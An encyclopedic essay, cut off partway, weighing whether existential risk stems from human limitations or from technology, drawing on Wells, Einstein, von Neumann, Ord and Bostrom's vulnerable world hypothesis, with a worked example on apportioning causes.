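# Do humanity's existential risks come from human limitations or from technology?

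## What the question asks and where it comes from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in a 2002 essay. Most people who study such risks now think that the larger ones come from human activity rather than from nature, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame human limitations, because people overlook warnings, care too little about distant harm and fail to act together even when that would save them. Others blame technology, because people with the same weaknesses lived for a very long time without any means of ending the species.

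In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years. Human minds have probably changed little in the last few tens of thousands of years. A child from that time, brought up today, would presumably learn to read and drive like anyone else. Humans have had the power to end civilization for about eighty years, counting from the first atomic bomb, or somewhat less, counting from the first large nuclear arsenals.

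A person who blames technology can point out that during the long period before 1945, people had the same minds but no nuclear bombs, and there was no danger of this kind. A person who blames human minds can compare our world with one that has the same physics but a more prudent species, which might never have built the bombs or might have locked them away. Both comparisons seem sound, but each identifies only half of the cause.

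### Limitations, hazards and two kinds of risk

A global catastrophe does serious damage worldwide, but the damage need not be permanent. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Humanity has been through several disasters at or near a global scale but no existential catastrophe, so anyone making an argument about existential risk has to extrapolate from smaller events.

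A human limitation here means a lasting weakness in how people know, care or act together. Such a weakness may still be curable, and it may lie in how a group works rather than in any member's brain. This is why there is interest in collective intelligence, a group's ability to combine what its members know and solve many kinds of problems.

Human limitations are different from natural hazards, though the two are easy to confuse because the literature usually sorts risks into "natural" and "anthropogenic" (caused by humans). *The Precipice*, David Atkinson's (2020) review of Ord's book of the same name, gives asteroid strikes, supervolcanic eruptions and stellar explosions as examples of natural risks. A human limitation, such as a parliament's refusal to pay for the telescopes that would find an asteroid, can contribute to the same disaster as a natural hazard. The word "anthropogenic" covers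 both the bomb and the people who quarrel over it. Ord attributes far more risk to human causes than to natural ones, but that does not settle whether the risk comes from human limitations or from technology.

Limitations come in three kinds, and the remedies differ.

- **Failures of knowledge.** People do not see the danger. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators, and later spray cans, for some forty years before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that the gases would break down ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had to be greedy or quarrelsome for the damage to begin.
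- **Failures of motivation.** People see the danger and do not care enough to act. A government may have read the engineers' report on a weak dam and still put off the repair, because the flood will probably come in its successor's time.
- **Failures of coordination.** People see the danger, care about it, and still cannot act together. The crews of a fishing fleet may all know that the stock is collapsing and all want fish next year, but a crew that stays in port only leaves its catch to the others. The outcome is worse for every crew than one they could have reached by acting together.

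One can tell these apart by asking what would have happened if everyone had known, and then if everyone had also cared. More facts about fish would not save the fleet, which needs a quota and someone to enforce it. In real cases the failures overlap, because a party to a coordination failure often has a motive not to look hard at the evidence, and rivals stop sharing what they know. Still, the proposed remedies roughly follow the division. Cognitive enhancement, which means raising people's ability to think by education, drugs, genetics or devices, aims mainly at failures of knowledge. Moral enhancement means strengthening people's motivation to act well, in some proposals by biological means. Treaties and enforcement deal mostly with coordination.

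Bostrom also distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Someone living in a house with bad wiring, for example, faces some chance of fire each year until they rewire the house or move out. If the yearly chance is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one fire in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A yearly chance of 1 per cent comes to about 63 per cent over a century.

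A step risk, by contrast, is one that people run once, while passing through a transition such as a surgical operation. A patient who waits a year still faces the operation's risk only once and may use the time to find a better surgeon, though the illness continues meanwhile and is a state risk. For humanity, the usual example of a state risk is standing nuclear arsenals, and the usual example of a step risk is the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Slow remedies such as education look weak against a high state risk, because the danger accumulates before they take effect. They may be worth waiting for before a step, if people can postpone it.

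### From Wells to Ord

The idea that human understanding lags behind human power predates the atomic bomb. In *The Outline of History* (1919–20), the English novelist H. G. Wells wrote that human history "becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe". Writing just after the First World War, he thought that telegraphs, aircraft and world trade had made the nation state too small a unit of government. Without political unity, he believed, men "must perish by their own inventions".

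Wells thought the obstacle lay in people's minds, in prejudice, national feeling and selfishness. But he believed that education and suggestion had put much of it there, and that better education could remove it. He expected a united world to release a vast amount of talent "without supposing any change in human quality". He also admitted that the image of a race was incomplete, because nobody could measure how much people had to learn or how soon they could learn it. Two decades later, Wells (1938) proposed in *World Brain* a permanent world encyclopaedia that would pool knowledge and serve peace, an early version of the case for collective intelligence.

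The atomic bomb gave the argument a specific subject. In May 1946 Albert Einstein, as chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans asking for $200,000 to teach the public about the new danger. The New York Times' *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein* (1946) printed the still-quoted line that the power of the atom "has changed everything save our modes of thinking". The quotation site WIST lists the better-known saying that people cannot solve problems with the thinking that created them as one of several variants. The telegram's wording is narrower, since it concerns one invention and the failure to adjust to it.

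Einstein described the adjustment he wanted in an interview a month later, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*. He said the human race was in "a new habitat to which it must adapt its thinking". Armies had once given a nation's life and culture some protection, but he argued that rockets with atomic warheads ended this, because no defence could be perfect and one missile could destroy a city. America's lead would not last either, since any patient group of researchers could learn the same physics. He concluded that survival required a world authority and eventually a world state.

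Vision's *Wanted*, a magazine article on the interview, quotes him as acknowledging that science "has brought forth this danger" but placing the real problem in human minds and hearts. His reasoning starts from a change in weapons, even though he seems to blame human nature. The old thinking had failed to prevent two world wars, but it threatened survival only when the weapons changed.

The psychologist Robert Holt (2015), in *Meeting Einstein's challenge*, takes the psychological half much further. He argues that nuclear weapons call for systems thinking, which looks at relationships and patterns rather than at single elements such as the size of an enemy's arsenal. In studies of adult development, he says, only the most mature people could think this way. He acknowledges that the data all come from the United States. He also notes that ordinary voters chose Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt,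 and concludes that society can meet the challenge with the people it already has. If a wise minority in the right posts is enough, the trouble may lie less in the average mind than in how societies pick leaders and what they allow those leaders to do.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to found game theory and had worked on the American atomic bomb, rejected the whole diagnosis in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He wrote in *Fortune* that the crisis "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". He argued that industry made transport, communication and the use of energy faster, but most human activities kept their old tempo because it depends on reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological facts. People therefore used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, and factories, armies and states spread outwards. As long as there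 was room to spread, this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the middle of the twentieth century, these operations had reached the size of the earth, so further expansion could no longer absorb the tensions.

Von Neumann feared that, with nuclear weapons, even a minor invention might decide a war before anyone could develop a counter to it. People had said during the First World War that the admiral of the British fleet could lose the empire in an afternoon, but the navies of that time were fairly safe from technical surprise.

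No other early text puts technology first so clearly, yet it also brings in human limits. One of its premises is that the tempo of human life is fixed. Von Neumann also calls the world "undersized and underorganized", and the second of those words is about human organization, not geography. In an extract that the Institute for Advanced Study reprints, he treats political order as changeable, saying that technical changes smaller than those then in prospect "profoundly transform political and social relationships". He denied that human error caused the crisis, but he relied on human judgement to get through it. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he offers only a series of "small, correct decisions" as a safeguard, and LawSnap's wiki entry on the essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, lists the qualities on which he thought survival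 would depend as "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought judgement could improve without a change in human nature. He set out his view in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the United States Air Force. He had decided in 1951 to spend his career helping mankind to cope with "complexity and urgency", as he recalled in *The Augmentation System Framework* (Engelbart, 1988). The 1962 report starts by claiming that the complexity of human problems grows faster than population and output, and that the need for quick solutions grows too. Its main idea is that everyone who faces a complex problem extends their native ability by four means: artifacts (physical tools, including those for handling symbols), language, methodology and training. The report proposes improving the trained person together with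 the artifacts, language and methodology that person uses.

Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what held most people back, and he saw no reason a concerted effort couldn't bring gains comparable to those in travel since the horse and the sailing boat. One illustration in his report shows the result of tying a brick to a pencil to "de-augment" the writer. If he was right, a mind's limits depend partly on its tools and methods, so the fact that minds have changed little proves less than it seems to. However, he was writing about the work of diplomats, scientists and architects, not about extinction, and the aids he had in mind would help weapons designers just as readily.

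In *Pale blue dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and soon afterwards gain the means to alter their world. Some of these civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what he called the time of perils. Those that perish are "not so lucky or so prudent". Since luck plays a part, survival up to a given date does not prove prudence. In his last interview, transcribed in part in nLab's *Carl Sagan*, he worried about a society that depends on science while hardly anyone understands it, a "combustible mixture of ignorance and power". The human limitation in this case is a lack of knowledge, among the voters of a democracy as much as among their leaders.

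The idea in its current form owes most to Ord (2020), who describes a widening gap between humanity's power and its wisdom in *The precipice*. He writes that humanity lacks the necessary "maturity, coordination and foresight". This list roughly matches the three kinds of limitation, with foresight corresponding to knowledge and maturity, more loosely, to motivation. Adding wisdom or holding back power could narrow the gap. In the longer extract *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he wants people to manage present risks and to become a society that never again poses such risks to itself. A reviewer in the Australian Book Review thought Ord didn't go far enough in calling for limits on power, complaining that on AI he "seems to lack the courage of his convictions" and asks only for caution.

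### The main answers and the evidence

People who mainly blame human limitations expect dangerous inventions to keep coming. They think banning one only delays disaster, because another will eventually destroy a species that cannot heed warnings or keep agreements. They see raising collective intelligence as the lasting remedy. People who mainly blame technology reply that wisdom grows slowly, if at all, and that unwise people lived safely enough without certain tools. They would rather control, delay or give up those tools.

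Many writers, including Ord and Bostrom, blame the combination of human limitations and technology. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would by default devastate a civilization governed as loosely as the present one. Others object to the word "humanity". They point out that particular governments, armed forces and companies build the dangerous technologies, and that most people have no say in it. They conclude that the blame and the remedy belong with those institutions rather than with the species.

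The choice has practical consequences for advanced AI. Someone who mainly blames human limitations may see AI as a way to help people judge and agree, or as one more power that they will mishandle. Someone who mainly blames technology is more likely to see a separate danger in misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend. Better cooperation would give the makers more time to find misalignment, but would not by itself show them how to correct it.

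Nobody can rerun the twentieth century with wiser people or without nuclear fission, so the evidence is indirect. Experts have estimated the size of particular risks, but their estimates rest largely on judgement. The nuclear and pandemic records allow some comparison. If the same weapon or virus led to different outcomes under different procedures, people and institutions probably made the difference. The technology or the germ mattered more if careful and careless handlers fared alike. These records are biased, because only a civilization that has survived can compile them. Experiments on groups avoid that bias and can change one thing at a time, such as whether members may talk to one another or punish cheats, but the stakes are usually only a few dollars. Trials of AI as an aid to judgement test whether tools in Engelbart's spirit help people reason and agree. The AI incidents and pauses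 of 2026 show how companies and governments acted when they had a dangerous new technology and had already been warned about it, which no laboratory can reproduce.

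## Can a danger be divided between people and their tools?

People who say that existential risk comes more from human limitations than from technology, or the reverse, assume that the risk can be divided into parts that each have one cause. Some harms can be divided this way. If one factory tips 30 tonnes of a poison into a river and another tips 70, and the damage is proportional to the tonnage, the second factory caused 70 per cent of the damage. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Because each force has its own law and the forces add, physicists can work out which contributed more.

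The area of a rectangle, by contrast, cannot be divided into a share due to its width and a share due to its length. A rectangle 10 metres wide and 3 metres long has an area of 30 square metres, and it would have no area if either dimension were zero.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin makes the same point with the example of two men building a wall, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall would not show who contributed more.

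Lewontin criticized the claim that some percentage of a human trait is due to genes. Statisticians usually measure how much of the variation in a trait within a population is associated with genetic variation, and the result applies only to that population at that time. If everybody carries the same version of a gene, it accounts for none of the differences between them, however much it does in each body. Lewontin also points out that a simple change of environment can transform a trait even when the differences in it within a population are entirely genetic.

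The same difficulty arises in politics. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, asks whether the deaths of Iraqi children were due more to Saddam Hussein's regime or to international sanctions. He accepts Lewontin's criticism but proposes another measure of causal strength, so people who agree with Lewontin can still compare causes, though they must say which comparison they mean.

### A worked example

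The figures in this table are invented. They give the risk of an existential catastrophe per century in three imaginary worlds.

| | Weak coordination | Strong coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | 0.01% | not given |
| Advanced technology | 20% | 1% |

Suppose we live in the world with the 20 per cent risk. Removing the advanced technology would lower the risk to 0.01 per cent, so technology seems to explain 19.99 of the 20 points, or 99.95 per cent of the danger. Keeping the technology but making coordination strong would lower the risk to 1 per cent, so weak coordination seems to explain 19 of the 20 points, or 95 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to almost 195 per cent because most of the points disappear when either cause is removed, and so are counted twice.

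If the two causes strictly multiply, advanced technology raises the risk 2,000 times and weak coordination raises it 20 times, so the risk in the empty cell, a world with neither, would be 0.0005 per cent. Compared with that world, advanced technology alone adds about one percentage point and weak coordination alone adds about a hundredth of a point. The remaining 19 points appear only when both are present.

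One can still divide the danger by applying a rule. Averaging over the two orders in which the causes might arrive attributes about 52 per cent to technology and 48 per cent to weak coordination. Comparing the multipliers on a logarithmic scale gives about 72 and 28 per cent. Both rules are consistent, and the facts of the case give no reason to prefer either. A society may still need to apportion blame, even where it has to choose the method. A court, for example, may have to divide damages between two defendants. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines what it can mean to say that one cause was more important than another, and whether any of these meanings can support a division of legal responsibility.

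Three narrower questions do have answers. One is what changed over time. If coordination was always weak and only the tools improved, technology accounts for the whole rise from 0.01 to 20 per cent. This comparison with the long period before 1945 is sound as history, but it assigns no share of the risk to anything that stayed the same, much as Lewontin's statistics assign no share to a gene that everyone carries.

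Another question is what explains the difference in risk between societies. Among societies that all have advanced technology, coordination accounts for the whole gap between 20 and 1 per cent. But an existential catastrophe would destroy well-run and badly run societies alike, so researchers cannot make this comparison directly between countries that exist at the same time. They have to compare smaller harms, such as laboratory accidents or deaths in an epidemic, and hope that the larger ones have the same causes.

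People can lower the risk now by making tools less dangerous or by coordinating better. Suppose the risk is *R* = *T* × *W*, where *T* is the danger of the tools and *W* is the weakness of coordination. If *R* is 20 per cent, cutting either *T* or *W* by 10 per cent lowers it to 18 per cent, even if one factor has grown 2,000-fold and the other only 20-fold. The choice depends on what each cut would cost and whether anyone could carry it out. A person can therefore consistently believe that technology caused the whole historical rise in risk and spend all their effort on coordination.

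### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's best-known account of technological danger has this multiplying structure, though he doesn't put it in these terms. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back.

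Bostrom changes one fact of physics to show what a black ball might look like. Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would see the danger and try to keep it secret. But he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would find the same effect on their own. After explosions destroyed a few cities, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. In the version that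 Bostrom calls optimistic, people end up living without electricity and under constant surveillance, and anyone who owns the wrong materials is executed on the spot.

This story is one of the best arguments for blaming technology, because the people in it are no worse than those who lived through the real twentieth century. But it also depends on some people being willing to blow up a city, and on a state that cannot stop them all. Bostrom includes both conditions in his hypothesis. It holds that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

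That condition has three features. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

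He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output for over a decade. Devastation on this scale would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, though he mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential risk. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

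Bostrom classes easily made nuclear bombs as a Type 1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The danger depends on both how easy the technology is to use and how much damage each use does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilization probably would not last more than a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions.

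In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous harm. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whichever side struck first would survive. Each side might attack out of fear of the other. He adds in a note that a race to build superintelligence could take this form. In Type 2b, many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money. His example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, which would warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.

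Type 0 is a technology with a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Bostrom counts a case as Type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they had honestly misjudged the risk. Careful people make such errors. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

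These types correspond fairly well to different human limitations. Type 0 is a failure of knowledge, while Types 2a and 2b are mainly failures of coordination. Type 1 depends on the motives of a tiny minority, so a general rise in wisdom would barely reduce the danger if even one person in a million remained willing and able to cause a catastrophe. The single factor *W* in the worked example is therefore too simple, because how much a given human weakness matters depends on which technology arrives.

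### Four remedies and their dangers

The first of four responses Bostrom considers is to restrict technology. He thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate for ever. But he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, researchers could choose not to develop laser methods that would make uranium enrichment cheaper.

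Changing what people want would reduce the Type 1 risk less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many of them a new weapon would require. Each user might be able to kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number required could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the residual helps only if that number falls between its old size and its new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 per cent of a range of three powers and 5 per cent of a range of six.

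Greater altruism also has a limited effect on Type 2b. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of perhaps less than 1 per cent of income would tempt half the world's population into a damaging act. If greater altruism doubled that threshold to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only where the gain fell between the two figures. Friendlier attitudes would help most in Type 2a, where only a few governments matter. Two nuclear powers on terms as friendly as those between Finland and Sweden would have little reason to strike first.

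Bostrom thinks a general solution would require the two remaining options, preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would mean an institution, or one dominant power, that could compel states to give up a dangerous technology.

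He acknowledges that both could go badly wrong. Despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and majorities could use it to crush unusual ways of living. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would remain to show that people could live better. Stronger policing at home might also make war between states more dangerous, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own citizens. Better coordination inside each country can therefore reduce one type of risk while raising another. Lewontin describes a similar pattern in genetics, where a strain that is hardier than another at one temperature may be weaker at a different temperature.

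Bostrom doubts that the world could safely wait for a clear warning before building these systems, because international agreements can take decades and a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of notice. He suggests that states could build the surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused, but accepts that just building it would make oppression more likely. He doesn't say whether the protection would outweigh that risk, and claims only that the hypothesis counts in favour of stronger policing and governance.

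Readers could cite Bostrom on either side of the argument about blame. He traces the "root cause" of the exposure to the two gaps in governance, which most people would call human limitations. Yet he defines technology broadly enough to include institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. Under that definition, a new totalitarian creed or a world government could be a black ball, and a better method of negotiating treaties would be a protective invention. The broad definition suits his purpose because ideas can be dangerous too, but it puts institutions on both sides of any division between people and their tools. The worked example needs a narrower definition, in which technology means devices and the know-how for making and using them, and institutions are part of how people act together.

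### Objections to the urn

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that Bostrom's urn makes invention look too random. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, much as players of strategy games consult a "tech tree", and find the dangerous ones, the urn's black balls, before anyone invents them. Ćirković argues that restricting technology looks hopeless to Bostrom in the way that repairing a car looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do, though a mechanic with a good mental map of the car finds it routine.

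Bostrom already partly accounts for this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and his advice about uranium enrichment assumes that people can sometimes foresee danger. Ćirković offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's remedies, not as a refutation. A good map would also raise Szilard's problem, because it would show everybody where the black balls were. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who think the mapping impossible, and recalls confident predictions that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Such examples show that sceptics are sometimes wrong, but not that the mapping would work.

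He also argues that the size of the apocalyptic residual is not fixed and that totalitarian rule enlarges it by brutalizing people. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the people it is supposed to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, although the mechanism is plausible enough. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the residual would lower the risk from Type 1 only slightly, so doubling it should raise that risk only slightly.

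Some critics want more technology, and sooner. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this by imagining an urn that holds a deadly ball and another ball that is its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time will get the deadly one first half the time, but drawing both together always provides the antidote. Broad progress would thus make a defence more likely to arrive in time, and fast progress would shorten the wait when it arrives late. For example, cheap vaccines could limit the harm from a biological attack, and people could live further apart if nuclear bombs became easy to make.

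This works only if every danger has an antidote that people can use in time. According to the post, that is almost certain because harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. But their number doesn't make any of them a defence against a particular weapon. Bostrom allows for technologies that favour destruction however far science advances. Even a real antidote must go through factories, regulators and clinics, and von Neumann's point that human reactions and habits keep their old pace applies to all of these. Faster invention could produce a vaccine sooner without vaccinating people much faster.

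The post is more persuasive about the remedy. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A global surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a motive to destroy its opponents. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more brutal one begun in a panic, and that designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. Both are possible, but he gives no evidence that either is likely, and he concedes that the second needs further study.

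### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

People who study floods and earthquakes divide disasters into three elements. The hazard is the damaging event, exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how easily the event harms them. A river in flood is a hazard, a town on the flood plain is exposed, and a hospital with its generators in the basement is vulnerable. If any of the three is missing, there is no disaster. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this scheme to existential risk in 2018. Cremer and Kemp note in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it too, and that risk assessors now often add a fourth element, the danger that comes from the response.

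Cremer and Kemp complain that most people who write about existential risk look only at hazards, such as engineered germs, hostile AI and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a given process raises the overall chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. They point out that a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it knocked out critical infrastructure and the failures spread. They also argue that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might look safe on its own, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would return rapidly.

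Bostrom uses "vulnerability" differently, to mean a whole situation in which some technology would devastate civilization by default. The older scheme is better suited to the question of blame, because technology and human limitations both appear under every heading. Engineers may create a hazard such as an enhanced virus. Airlines increase exposure by carrying passengers between continents within a day, and hospitals become more vulnerable when they keep no spare supplies. A government that hides the outbreak makes the response worse. None of these problems comes wholly from people or wholly from tools, but each suggests something specific to fix. If a hazard would kill everyone wherever they were, though, exposure and vulnerability are already total, so the only option is to prevent it.

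### Does "humanity" endanger itself?

In both the worked example and Bostrom's urn, humanity is a single actor with a single level of coordination. Cremer and Kemp object to this, quoting Ord's hope that "we" will steer humanity to safety and asking who "we" are. They argue that the people who decide about dangerous technologies are a small, unrepresentative group. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would probably not have been chosen in a random draw from the population. They think such elites help create the risk, and that the field studying it shares too many of the elites' interests.

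A small number of people largely control decisions about nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president alone can order their use. A few companies build the most capable AI systems. If the average person cares too little about the distant future, that would therefore explain little about why the weapons exist, and a programme to make the average person wiser might leave the same people making the decisions.

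The objection also applies to the remedies, because emergency powers go to those who already govern. Cremer and Kemp argue that elites do panic in disasters but that mass panic is a myth. They cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers available, even after controlling for severity and size. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since badly governed countries may both grant more powers and protect people worse. Still, the correlation casts doubt on the assumption that more control makes people safer.

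Someone who blames the species can answer that replacing the decision-makers would change little. The nuclear states include democracies, one-party states and a hereditary dictatorship, and they all fear their rivals. Bostrom notes that even without its spies, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb within another year or two. On this view, competition puts any group of people under the same pressure.

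Cremer and Kemp doubt that competition is so decisive. After American forces tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and research seems to have declined. They add that early factory owners chose steam engines when water mills were still more efficient, because steam let them build in towns full of people desperate for work. These cases count against the idea that every powerful technology is inevitable. The weather ban is weaker evidence about weapons that work well, since it isn't clear how much military advantage its signatories gave up.

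The institutional view also fits some dangers better than others. It fits Type 2a, where a few powerful actors hold the means of destruction. It fits Type 2b less well, because millions of drivers and farmers do the damage, though companies and governments shape their choices. In Type 1, the danger is that the means of destruction are no longer confined to the elite, so giving ordinary people more power would not help.

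It is also uncertain whether the public would be more cautious than its rulers. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate on which risks are worth taking. Bostrom expects that the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Neither idea has been properly tested.

A defender of the species-level view can go further and call minority rule itself a coordination failure, because most people would prefer less danger but cannot act together to restrain the few who create it. This is a fair reply, but it concedes that the weakness lies in how societies share power, which people have often changed, and not in something fixed in every human mind. The two views also lead to different expectations. If particular institutions create the danger, it should fall and stay lower when they lose power, even if the technology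 and the population remain the same. If rivalry between human groups creates it, the danger should return, because the institutions' successors will soon face the same incentives.

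## Would greater collective intelligence lower the risk?

People who reasoned better together might see a danger sooner and agree on a way out, whether it comes from particular institutions or from rivalry in general. *Are All Existential Risks Equivalent to a Lack of General Collective Intelligence?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea furthest. It proposes a "general collective intelligence", a system that would organize people into a single problem-solver far more able than any of its members. The essay argues that existential risks persist because the problems or their solutions are too complex for individuals and ordinary groups to understand reliably, and that every such risk therefore comes down to the lack of such a system.

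The argument does not fully support the conclusion. Even if such a system could prevent every catastrophe, its absence would not be the cause of any of them, just as the lack of a sprinkler may let a house burn down but does not start the fire.

Many dangers are also easy to understand. The fishing crews in the earlier example know exactly what is happening to the stock. The essay responds that a general collective intelligence could show everyone how cooperating on one thing, such as making better mobile phones, helps them cooperate on everything else, even gardening. That would help people who misjudge their interests, but not those who correctly judge that they gain by cheating. The essay also predicts that the system could bind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to human well-being. But it says that builders could reuse parts of the system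 to make an AGI, so the remedy might bring one of the dangers closer. Nobody has built a general collective intelligence, and the essay supports these predictions only with a proposed experiment.

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) make the more moderate claim that a group that combines its members' knowledge well should cope better with a plague, a crop failure or a dangerous invention, without knowing in advance which will come. They compare humanity to a tightrope walker, who could study every gust of wind or carry a balancing pole that helps against all of them. They call anything that helps against many risks at once "infrastructure".

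Some of Yang and Sandberg's examples concern finding things out. The geochemist Clair Patterson built a network of people worried about lead in the environment, much as Molina and Rowland drew attention to the threat to the ozone layer. In one contest, teams raced to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them all in less than nine hours by rewarding people both for finding balloons and for recruiting others likely to find them. Yang and Sandberg suggest that similar methods could locate carriers of a disease. Other examples concern adapting once a disaster has begun, as when websites pooled Covid-19 data that governments had not put in a usable form.

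These examples support the claim for disasters that leave survivors who can learn. Yang and Sandberg themselves say that central control may suit cases where avoiding a severe disaster matters more than anything else. They also say that societies often create protective institutions only after disaster strikes, but after an extinction nobody would be left to create them.

### When goals conflict

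Yang and Sandberg define collective intelligence as processing distributed information effectively "in order to reach common goals". A group can become much better at reaching its common goals while becoming more dangerous to everyone outside it. The Manhattan Project, for example, was collectively intelligent by almost any standard. It combined the knowledge of thousands of physicists, chemists and engineers who shared the goal of building the first atomic bombs, and it gave humanity a new way to destroy itself.

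Yang and Sandberg recognize that conflicting interests are a central problem, but they think differences can be a strength if combined in the right way, as in a school of fish. Each fish senses only the water around it and prefers its own direction, but because the fish respond to their neighbours, the school can react to food, temperature and predators that most of them cannot detect.

The fish disagree mainly because they have different information. If they all knew where the predator was, most would want to go the same way. But two companies racing to build the same product may conflict even if they have identical information, because each wants to be first and sharing information can't make them both first.

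Greater intelligence can make such conflicts worse or better. If every crew in the fishing fleet buys better sonar, each catches more and the stock collapses sooner. If the crews instead use their ingenuity to design a quota that nobody can secretly exceed, the stock may recover. The outcome depends on whether the rivals become better at competing or at making agreements. Better forecasts and better-run teams don't determine which of these happens. Laboratory studies of groups mostly give members a shared task rather than competing goals.

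### The case for moral enhancement first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that making people cleverer could increase the risk. They set out the argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and expanded it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

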